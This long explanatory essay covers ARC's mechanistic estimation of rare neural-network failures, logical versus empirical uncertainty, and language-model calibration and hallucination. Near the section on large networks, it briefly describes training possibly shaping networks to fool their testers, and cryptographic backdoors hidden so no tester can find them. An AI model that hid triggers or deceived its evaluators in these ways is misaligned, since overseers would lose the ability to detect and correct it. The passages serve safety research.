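Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as the width n grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. They ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get the true averages.

At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. These comparisons are based on arithmetic operations. In running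 time, cumulant propagation was often slower than sampling because ARC had not optimised its code.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of a rare event. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its relative error was under 30%. Sampling's typical error for such events is ten times the probability itself, so guessing zero would be more accurate. The method continued to beat all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695.

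ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training adjusts a network on sampled inputs, so it doesn't penalize a disaster that occurs only on inputs outside the sample. *Mechanistic training* would instead adjust the network to lower an estimate that includes the disaster's probability. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used only mechanistic estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It learned well but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

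### Depth and the estimation contest

Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate in deeper networks because each layer adds more approximations. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, a network eight times as deep could have 512 times the squared error.

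In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its methods. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any technique, including sampling, but predicts that the best possible techniques will not use sampling at all. The first main round used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The best entries in that round tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a notice from AIcrowd, which hosts the contest.

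Many of those entries also used the network's structure. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey, describes programs that skipped units that had not fired in a pilot run and calculated the first layer's effect exactly. One team built a mechanistic estimator that cut the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with the third-order version of ARC's method. Its error was still nearly eight times that of a carefully spaced set of sample inputs.

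To make cumulant methods more competitive, the organisers changed the second round to networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep. These have the same ratio of depth to width as the four-layer networks in Wu and colleagues' paper, so the conjectured error bound is the same. The round closed on 17 October 2026. The first round had already shown that the advantage over sampling depends on the shape of the network, even when all the weights are random.

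### Trained networks and hidden structure

Random networks are also easier to estimate than trained ones. The method works because the values inside a wide random network are nearly Gaussian, so low-order cumulants describe them well. Training can create high-order relationships between units that the method would discard. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the results so far to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing "inductive step" is a way to update the estimator after each step of training.

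One proposal is to find a more structured random process that could plausibly have produced the trained weights, and then treat the weights as a typical sample from it. ARC does not think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A description of the weights would then not help predict what the network does with the scrambled version.

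Cryptography suggests a more general obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be *obfuscated*, or rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be no better than running it. ARC proposes running an explaining algorithm alongside the training algorithm, to record each new piece of structure as it forms, before it can be obfuscated. ARC conjectures that this would take about as long as the training itself, roughly doubling the total computation. The plan would not help an engineer who received only the finished network.

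ARC believes that whenever a computation departs from what a simple argument predicts, some structure explains why, a claim it calls the *no-coincidence principle*. The principle is hard to test because failing to find an explanation never proves that none exists. Progress on trained networks would be the best evidence for it, but there has been little. In its 2025 post, ARC reported partial results for networks with one hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. In its 2026 essay, ARC concedes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

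### What counts as mechanistic

The matching sampling principle also depends on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has formally defined. ARC's working rule is that a mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule covers the parts of a network as well as the whole, so an estimator may not measure the correlation between two units on 100 inputs and assume that it holds for the rest. An estimator may choose at random which cases to check, as in the prime-factor example, provided it draws no conclusion about the cases it skips. But without a formal definition, the principle cannot be proved, and its defenders can always answer a counterexample by saying that a better mechanistic estimator exists.

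ARC spent about six months trying to replace the rule with a purely mathematical test. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, by enough to make the corresponding sum finite. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for mechanistic estimators by looking for finite sums.

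On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample disproves a closely related version of the conjecture and makes the original very likely false. Another weakness of the test was that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it without being mechanistic. Finite sums are possible for some problems, including random logical formulas, but they cannot serve as a general definition.

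The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimators do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues call it a small setback for that principle and a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal substitute. They also regret spending about a person-year on a problem that AI systems would likely soon be able to solve.

### Inputs from the world

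Even a perfect analysis of a network cannot show which inputs the network will receive. Alignment Research Center researchers acknowledge that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or for relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. They accept sampling for this purpose because training has shaped the network to look good to its developers, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the inputs that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

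The two approaches can work together. Suppose the loads on the engineer's part follow a Gaussian distribution with a known spread but an unknown average, and the part breaks under any load above a fixed limit. The engineer doesn't know that the limit is two standard deviations above the average, so about 2.3% of loads would break the part. The engineer measures T loads. Counting the share above the limit gives an expected squared error of about 0.022/T. Estimating the average load and calculating the share from the Gaussian formula gives about 0.003/T, so this method needs about an eighth as many measurements for the same accuracy.

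The gain depends on the loads being Gaussian. If extreme loads are more common than the formula implies, the calculated share stays wrong however many loads the engineer measures, while the simple count still approaches the true share. A model of the inputs can be wrong even without an adversary, so ARC's argument that the world is not adversarial does not remove this risk.

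## Is an unfinished computation like an observation not yet made?

ARC accepts sampling as a way to learn which inputs a program will receive, but wants to deduce what the program will do with them. That makes sense only if an unfinished computation differs in some important way from an observation not yet made, and at first sight the two look very similar.

### A sealed coin and a digit of pi

Suppose someone tosses a coin into a box and closes the lid before anyone sees how it landed. They offer the engineer's assistant one ticket that pays 100 dollars if the coin shows heads and another that pays 100 dollars if the trillionth decimal digit of pi is odd. Both facts are already fixed, and the assistant knows neither. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, credit Émile Borel with the point that one can sensibly be uncertain about a coin that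 has already landed. With some effort, the assistant can find out either fact, by lifting the lid or by running a long computation. Until it does, a credence of 0.5 seems right for both heads and an odd digit, and so does paying up to 50 dollars for either ticket.

Unlimited computing power would reveal the digit but not the coin, while an X-ray scanner would do the reverse. The first fact is a common objection to treating the two alike, but a difference in how we could find the answers doesn't show that the two kinds of ignorance need different mathematics.

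Another reply is that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. But this toss landed only one way. We treat it as open by thinking of it as one of many similar tosses, about half of which land heads, and we can equally think of the digit as one of many we haven't looked up. People who see a real difference answer that a description of the coin landing the other way contains no contradiction, while a description of pi with a different digit does. Whether that matters depends on whether a reasoner ever has to use such a description.

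People who rely on encryption already treat logical uncertainty as if it were empirical. An eavesdropper who intercepts a long encrypted message usually has enough information to determine what it says, because only one key turns it into sensible text. But finding that key could mean trying 2^128 keys, or about 3 × 10^38, so in practice the contents are as hidden as if the eavesdropper had never intercepted the message.

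In all these examples, a known procedure is certain to give an answer. An open conjecture may have no such procedure, so nobody can say how much computation it would take to settle it, or whether any finite search would. The comparison with an unmade observation is therefore strongest for cases like the stress calculation.

### Credence 1 only in what the reasoner has worked out

Under the betting argument for coherence, it is irrational to accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible case, and only logically consistent cases count as possible. To allow for both empirical and logical ignorance, Hacking proposed in 1967 that a case should count as possible until the reasoner has ruled it out by observation or reasoning. A theorem then needs a credence of 1 only once the reasoner knows it is true.

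Suppose a program will output a whole number x. The assistant has a credence of 0.3 that x = 2, 0.2 that x = 3, and 0.1 that x² − 5x + 6 = 0. The equation factors as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so it holds exactly when x is 2 or 3, and coherence requires a credence of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 in it. A bookmaker who notices this can trade tickets that each pay 100 dollars if a given claim is true. The bookmaker sells the assistant a ticket on x = 2 for 30 dollars and one on x = 3 for 20 dollars, and buys a ticket on the equation from the assistant for 10 dollars. The payouts cancel, so the assistant loses 40 dollars whatever x is.

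On Hacking's view, the assistant is not yet irrational, because it has not ruled out the case in which x is 2 and the equation is false, where it would gain 60 dollars. Once it factors the equation, it must rule that case out and change its credences. On this view, logical and empirical learning both work by eliminating cases.

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, warns that some versions of this idea are empty, because if a case is possible whenever the reasoner thinks it might be true, we can explain away any inconsistency. If rain and snow exclude each other, someone who gives 0.5 to rain, 0.5 to snow and 0.75 to "rain or snow" seems to have made a mistake. But we can always say that this person thinks both might fall together. A student who accepts every step of a proof and still doubts its conclusion escapes criticism in the same way.

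Dogramaci would apply the rules only to what a person has considered, or ought to have considered, and is in a position to know. That includes conclusions one simple step away, but not remote theorems for which the person has no proof. The boundary is vague, because factoring a quadratic is a simple step for some people and not for others. The boundary is easier to draw for a machine that keeps a record of what it has derived. If the finished stress calculation is in the assistant's memory but the component that outputs probabilities never reads it, the assistant has clearly broken the rules.

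The philosopher David Christensen argues that logical failures differ in kind from gaps in information. In his example, Kelly and Cherry both know that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but only Kelly knows that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, and only Kelly seems irrational. Dogramaci replies that Kelly is at fault because the conclusion matters to her and takes one easy step to reach. Similarly, a person crossing a busy street ought to notice the traffic. If that is right, easy and important inferences are obligatory for the same reason as easy and important observations. That reason wouldn't require anyone to work out a remote digit of pi, which is neither easy nor important.

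### Einstein's theory and Mercury's orbit

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber used Hacking's idea to solve a problem about scientific evidence. Einstein argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 by showing that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century, so their credence in it was already 1. Conditionalising on something with a credence of 1 changes nothing, so the shift seemingly could not have supported the theory, even though it plainly raised Einstein's confidence.

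Garber's answer is that Einstein learned a logical fact, namely that the theory entails the shift. Garber gives this fact a credence of its own and treats it as a single statement with no internal structure, so coherence doesn't force its credence to be 0 or 1. Here are the credences in his numerical example, applied to Mercury:

| | Theory entails the shift | Theory does not entail it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
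| Theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Discovering the entailment eliminates the middle column. The credence in the theory rises from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, although nobody has made a new observation. If Einstein had designed the theory to produce the shift, he would have known about the entailment from the start, so it would not have raised his credence in the theory.

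Garber also considered a simpler rule, under which someone who discovers that a theory entails the evidence only raises their credence in the evidence given the theory to 1. But that credence is already 1 when the evidence is old, so the theory would gain no support.

The proposal shows that a logical discovery can support a theory, but not that it must. If we change the top row to 0.1 and 0.3 and the bottom row to 0.3 and 0.3, the credences are still coherent and credence in the theory still starts at 0.4, but discovering the entailment now lowers it to 0.25. The same problem arises with empirical evidence, as the raven example showed, because coherence alone doesn't determine whether evidence supports a theory or counts against it.

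Treating entailments as unstructured statements causes another problem. Someone could assign probability 0.9 to "A entails B", 0.9 to "B entails C" and 0 to "A entails C" without breaking any of Garber's rules. His proposal permits logical ignorance but doesn't determine how much of it is reasonable. Logical induction is meant to fill that gap.

### Testing whether a number is prime

Some computations give evidence by degrees, much as repeated measurements do. If n is prime and a is any whole number from 1 to n − 1, dividing a^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea, and a prime always passes it. For any odd number that is not prime, at least three quarters of the possible values of a make it fail, so with a randomly chosen a it passes at most a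 quarter of the time.

Suppose the assistant picks a random odd number near 10^300. About one in 345 such numbers is prime, so its prior that the number is prime is about 0.003. Each test the number passes multiplies the odds that it is prime by at least 4. After five passes the credence is at least 0.75, and after ten it is at least 0.9997. A number that isn't prime has a chance of at most 4^(−50), or about 10^(−30), of passing 50 tests. These are ordinary Bayesian updates, even though arithmetic already determines whether the number is prime.

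However, part of this evidence is empirical, because the bound of one quarter depends on choosing a at random. If the tester always uses the same values, someone can construct a composite number that passes. In 1995 François Arnault constructed one with 397 digits that passes for every prime a below 307. Nobody knows a comparable random test for the parity of a remote digit of pi, so a partly finished computation of that digit may leave the credence at 0.5 until the end.

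### Numerical calculation as inference

*Probabilistic numerics* extends the comparison to calculations in general. It puts a prior on the unknown result of a calculation and treats each intermediate result as data. In 1988 the statistician Persi Diaconis asked what it means to "know" a function when we have its formula but can't work out its integral. We can evaluate the function at a few points and infer the rest from those values.

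Suppose the stress at load x is x², and the assistant wants the average stress as the load goes from 0 to 1. It evaluates the formula at 11 evenly spaced loads and uses a Brownian motion prior, which treats the function as a jagged random path. The posterior mean joins the 11 points with straight lines and gives an average of 0.335, which is 0.0017 above the true average of 1/3. With a prior variance of 1 per unit of load, the posterior standard deviation is 0.029, about 17 times the actual error, because the real function is much smoother than a Brownian path. So a prior over a calculation can be as unsuitable as a prior over metals. The method also assumes that values the assistant hasn't computed resemble neighbouring ones, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids.

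#### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite list of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. With n noisy observations, the posterior variance at a new point x is

k(x, x) − k_x K̂⁻¹ k_xᵀ

Here k_x is the row of covariances between the new point and the n observed points. K̂ is the *noisy Gram matrix*, which holds the covariances among the observed points, with the noise variance added to the diagonal. Computing its inverse takes time proportional to n³, so for large datasets engineers use approximations and usually ignore the resulting error.

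Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, developed methods that include this error in the reported uncertainty. Each step processes one weighted combination of the observations. After i steps, the method has a partial inverse C_i and reports

k(x, x) − k_x C_i k_xᵀ = [k(x, x) − k_x K̂⁻¹ k_xᵀ] + k_x (K̂⁻¹ − C_i) k_xᵀ

The part in square brackets is the *mathematical uncertainty*, which would remain after a complete calculation. The last term is the *computational uncertainty*, which falls to zero as the calculation finishes.

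Suppose the engineer has tested an alloy's strength at two temperatures and wants to predict it at a third. The noisy Gram matrix has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, the covariances with the new point are 0.8 and 0.6, and the prior variance is 1. The inverse has 0.75 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it, so the full calculation reduces the variance by 0.75 × (0.8² + 0.6²) − 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.51. Processing only the first test reduces it by 0.8² / 1.5 = 0.427.

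| Computation done | Reported variance | Part due to unfinished computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.51 |
| First test only | 0.573 | 0.083 |
| Second test only | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| One step on the sum of the two results | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Full calculation | 0.49 | 0 |

If the first result was 1.5 above expectation and the second was 0.5 below, processing only the first gives an estimate of 0.8 above expectation at the new temperature. The full calculation lowers that estimate to 0.55. The assistant should have expected a shift of about this size (0.25), because the square root of 0.083 is 0.29.

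In this model, an unprocessed result has the same effect as a missing one. If the engineer had never run the second test, the variance would also be 0.573, though all of it would then count as mathematical. The engineer could remove the 0.083 by running the test if the result is missing, or by doing the calculation if it is unprocessed.

The system usually can't determine how much of its uncertainty comes from missing data and how much from unfinished computation. Wenger and colleagues note that the total takes little computation, but calculating either part separately takes too much because it requires the full inverse. An assistant with 50,000 test results could therefore calculate its total uncertainty without being able to determine whether further computation would reduce it.

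Computing the total takes time proportional to n² × i, where n is the number of observations and i the number of steps. For 50,000 observations and 100 steps, that is about 500 times less than a full calculation, ignoring constant factors. Wenger and colleagues proved that the total never understates the mathematical uncertainty, and that its square root, once the noise is included, limits the worst-case error for functions of a given size, measured in a way that depends on the kernel. In experiments with up to 57,247 training examples, one version predicted about as well as a standard method while using half the computation. Another was more accurate than a popular approximation that summarises the data with a few representative points. However, that comparison used equal numbers of points, not equal computing time, and the new method is slower per point.

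In 2024 Wenger and other colleagues published a version whose running time grows only linearly with n, and trained it on 1.8 million observations in a few hours. The same year, Disha Hegde, Mohamed Adil and Jon Cockayne found that the usual methods can greatly overstate uncertainty, and proposed a better-calibrated version. Treating unprocessed data as unobserved is safe, but the system can miss much of what it could infer with little computation.

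Gaussian processes are also an unusually favourable case. The unknown part of the calculation depends on data that the prior already describes, so the same prior can describe the result. A digit of pi doesn't depend on any data, so a prior for it must come from somewhere else.

### Reasoning from a false supposition

One argument for treating logical uncertainty differently is that a false mathematical statement implies anything, but in classical logic a false empirical statement does too. Bloom and Demski's bettor used this principle to conclude that a bet on a digit of pi was worth half a billion dollars. The same reasoning would apply to the sealed coin. If the coin shows heads, then "if it shows tails, the bettor wins a billion dollars" is true, yet nobody concludes from this that a ticket on tails is worth a huge sum.

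The mistake is to confuse the credence in a conditional statement with a conditional credence. In classical logic, "if tails, then a billion dollars" is true whenever the coin lands heads, so the credence in it is 0.5. The value of the bet depends on the credence in winning a billion dollars given tails, which is 0.

The argument is somewhat stronger for the digit, because the axioms and the false parity together allow a proof that the bettor wins a billion dollars. But that proof has to include a proof that the parity is false. A bettor who hasn't found this refutation can't derive the prize, and one who has found it gives the parity a credence of 0, so the prize adds nothing to the bet's value. On Hacking's proposal, then, the bettor never has a reason to overpay.

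A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what a reasoner should imagine when forming a credence conditional on a false mathematical statement. For an observation, the reasoner can imagine all the cases in which it is true and see how often the hypothesis is true in them. But suppose that 7 = 11. Subtracting 7 from both sides and dividing by 4 gives 0 = 1, and adding 1 gives 1 = 2. Ordinary arithmetic still proves that 1 and 2 are different, and the supposition doesn't determine which derivation to keep.

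Hacking's reasoner doesn't have to decide, because it has already ruled out 7 = 11 and never needs to condition on it. For a supposition that is still open, the ratio P(h and e) / P(e) is enough to calculate the conditional credence, as in the Mercury table, and nobody has to describe an inconsistent world in full. The remaining problem is where the joint credences come from. An engineer can base credences about alloys and temperatures on physical models and past tests. There is no similar basis for saying how much the parity of a digit should affect one's credence in P ≠ NP, although "not at all" is a sensible first guess.

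### One thought can change many credences

A reasoner can choose when to make an observation and can first plan how to respond to each possible result. Planning ahead is harder with a calculation, because while planning the reasoner may discover other logical facts, including the answer.

Observation has this feature too, to a lesser degree. An inspector who opens a crate to count the parts may also notice rust. But the inspector can make a plan without opening the crate. Bayesian updating also requires working out how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and that work may itself change the reasoner's credences.

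A reasoner may also think of a statement to which it has never given a credence. When the assistant factors x² − 5x + 6, it has no earlier credence in "this factors into (x − 2)(x − 3)" and so can't conditionalise on it. It can only remove the cases that the factoring rules out and rescale its credences in the others. Given its earlier credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its new credence in the equation could be anywhere from 0 to 1/6, depending on how it had divided its credence among the cases. If it had never divided its credence among them, the rule doesn't determine a new credence.

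Experience can also teach people things they had no sentence for, as in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's standard example of glimpsing a cloth's colour by candlelight. The difference is therefore one of degree and depends on the computation. A stress program that runs separately and returns one number resembles a measuring instrument. Open-ended mathematical research resembles one much less, because the researcher can't list in advance what it might reveal.

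### Choices made before a logical coin is known

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov described a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, an agent who would pay expects to gain 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars. After tails, an agent who conditionalises on the result sees only a loss of 100 dollars and refuses to pay.

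A *logical coin* replaces the toss with a fact such as the parity of a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for money if the digit is odd and offers the reward if it is even. An agent who doesn't know the digit would make the same plan as before. If it expected a thousand such offers, each about a different digit, it would gain on average nearly 5 million dollars in total by paying whenever asked.

The two cases differ when the agent can do the computation itself. With an ordinary coin, Omega can predict the agent's response by simulating the agent and showing it tails. With a digit of pi that is really even, Omega would have to tell the simulated agent that it is odd. An agent able to compute the digit would then realise that it was in a simulation. It could agree to pay there, where it loses no real money, and refuse whenever the digit really was odd. To prevent this, Omega must work out what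 the agent would do if the agent's own calculation also came out odd. That requires a view about how the rest of arithmetic would change, which Hacking's proposal did not require.

It is also unclear which earlier state of ignorance the agent should respect. With an ordinary coin, the natural choice is the agent's state just before the toss. There is no such moment for a logical coin, because a fast reasoner may have known the digit all along, and a slow enough one wouldn't know whether 7 is odd. Few people would hand over 100 dollars because 7 turned out to be odd, even if they could remember not knowing. Under *updateless* decision theories, an agent should follow the plan that looked best before it learned anything, so applying them to logical coins requires choosing how much mathematics the agent knew when it made the plan.

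### Uncertainty about large neural networks

The difference between computation and observation may matter less for present AI systems than for the ones early safety researchers imagined, in which an AI with compact, intelligible code writes a smarter successor. Such an AI would have to trust computations that it had specified itself but could not predict. Cole Wyeth, a PhD student at the University of Waterloo whose advisers include Marcus Hutter, argued in 2025 that uncertainty about large neural networks, by contrast, is technically computational but works in practice like ordinary scientific uncertainty.

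Wyeth compares the situation to a neuroscientist who records someone's brain activity and tries to predict their next words. The recordings are too detailed for her to run her best model on all of them in time, so she uses a summary. She is then in much the same position as if her sensors had been coarse. Similarly, people can run a network on any particular input, but they don't know which inputs it will receive, and nobody has time to read all its training data. Someone who had read the data but couldn't work out what training would do with it would be no better off. Developers therefore learn about networks mainly by testing them, and Wyeth thinks an AI building its successor would probably train another network and face the same problem.

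The argument is convincing for questions about typical behaviour. The engineer can find out how often a network misjudges ordinary parts by testing it on a random sample of them, whether or not the uncertainty is logical.

It is less convincing for questions about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens, so testing can cover almost none of them. The neuroscientist with unread recordings can also go back and study a suspicious moment in detail, which the one with coarse sensors cannot do. Similarly, people who have a network's weights can search for inputs that set off a particular behaviour instead of waiting to come across one. Wyeth accepts that mathematical analysis of networks is useful, but regards it as ordinary applied mathematics that does not depend on a general theory of computational uncertainty. He expects such a theory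 to be about as hard as the major open problems of complexity theory.

Scientists ordinarily also assume that the laws of nature were not arranged to pass their tests. Training may have shaped a network to pass its tests, and a malicious developer certainly could, as Arnault did with his 397-digit number. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a hidden trigger in a network that no efficient tester could find by trying inputs. This counts against relying on tests alone. But studying the complete computation doesn't always help either, because they also showed how to hide the trigger in some simple kinds of network from someone who can read all the weights.

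## Whether language models know how uncertain they are

Ensembles, credal sets, conformal intervals and mechanistic estimates are all additions to an ordinary trained network. A simpler view is that a large enough language model doesn't need them, because it learns during training to report its own uncertainty.

There is a good argument that language models know how uncertain they are. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the continuations it rates at 0.9 occur only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, so training should lower them.

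In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that their larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answers. The models could also partly predict which questions they would get right, though less reliably on unfamiliar tasks. But developers now use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can undo this calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

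### Truth, correctness and ability

A request for a model's confidence can mean at least three things.

| Question | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true? | "The stress exceeds the limit" | The facts and the mathematics, whoever asks |
| Is my answer right? | "The stress is 212 megapascals, as I just calculated" | Checking that one answer |
| Could I solve this? | "I would get the stress right if I tried" | Many attempts by the same model |

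The probability that an answer is correct can be very different from the probability that a model will succeed in finding or proving it. A model could reasonably give 0.99 to P ≠ NP and almost 0 to its own chance of proving it. It could also solve a puzzle in only one attempt out of ten, but be nearly certain that a particular solution is correct because it has checked it.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out how confidence in an answer differs from confidence in an ability. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Let μ be the share of attempts that succeed and s the stated confidence. The expected Brier score on a single attempt is then

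(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

If μ is 0.6 and the model's forecast is 0.8, this comes to 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. A forecast of 0.6 would match the model's ability perfectly, but it would lower the score only to 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. The remaining 0.24 comes from the randomness of the attempt, and only someone who has seen the answer can reduce it.

The difference matters when the model can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)^k, or 97% for four attempts at μ = 0.6. A forecaster who knows only that one sampled answer was wrong would predict 0 for any number of attempts. Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts on competition mathematics with the model Qwen3-8B. Forecasts based on perfect knowledge of whether one answer was right had a mean squared error of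 0.054 for a single attempt and 0.154 for 64. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict the success rate. Its error fell from 0.047 for a single attempt to 0.013 for 64.

### Facts that appear only once

For particular facts, such as a stranger's birthday, the main obstacle is missing data. Kalai and colleagues relate the errors of a pretrained model to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text.

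Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday it gives nowhere else.

1. Remove one of the statements at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not give that person's birthday.
2. One more statement from the same source would therefore be about a person missing from the data roughly 20% of the time. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.
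3. A model that imitates the source faithfully will produce such statements about as often.
4. It has no way to know those dates, so it will get about 364 in 365 of them wrong.

The model should therefore be wrong in about 20% of its birthday statements, even if the training text contains no errors. The exact theorem is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ r − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

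Here r is the share seen once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With r = 0.2, m = 364 and N = 100 million, the bound is 0.18 − δ. With only a million examples it falls to about 0.08 − δ, so the simple rule that 20% seen once means 20% wrong needs a lot of data to hold.

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration. For all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if these frequencies differ, multiplying those probabilities by a constant would reduce the training loss. Pretraining should therefore make δ small.

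The bound doesn't constrain a model that always answers "I don't know", because such a model no longer imitates the text and its δ is large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations (plausible false statements) are not inevitable, since models can abstain.

The theorem allows for a pretrained model to have a good sense of its uncertainty. If a calibrated model has never seen someone's birthday, it gives each date a probability of about 1/365. It makes an error when it picks one date and states it as a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no warning, but the disagreement among them was a good sign that the model was guessing.

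The same paper has a more general bound that also covers calculations. The bound uses a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model must tell them apart using its own probabilities. A pretrained model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test, minus the miscalibration and a term that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Doing badly on the test therefore leads to errors in writing, whether or not the model is missing a fact. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The uncertainty here was logical, and a few lines of reasoning removed it. More reasoning would not help a model read a well-encrypted message, so the only sensible answer there may be "I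 don't know".

### Later tests of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the error rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to 50%. The error rate stayed below the share of facts seen once partly because miscalibration also rose, which weakens the bound.

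They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of them moved probability towards facts the models had learned well and cut errors by up to 40%. In larger language models they trained on short biographies, the method clearly reduced errors in six of eight settings. Calibration here means matching the text, including its rare facts, so someone who wants only true statements may prefer a model that avoids rare facts.

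*Innovation* (2026) proves that when only a small minority of statements are true, a model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data must usually make errors at a rate comparable to that probability, however much data it has. A model can avoid such errors entirely only if it never goes beyond its data.

But some of the new statements may be discoveries. The original theory treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for chemistry, where general rules make some untested compounds more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) adds a "frontier" of statements whose probability of being true, given the data, is between α and β. The expected ratio of discoveries to errors on this frontier is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 −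 β). For example, if every statement on the frontier has a 20% chance of being true, the model makes on average one discovery for every four errors.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models consistently made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once, although the effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. Training on rare facts thus seems to increase both errors and discoveries. A scientist could use proposals that are right one time in five if the model gave each a 20% chance of being right, but would waste a lot of time if the model presented them all as facts.

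### Tests that reward guessing

Developers try to remove errors after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model that is only 10% sure of its answer scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

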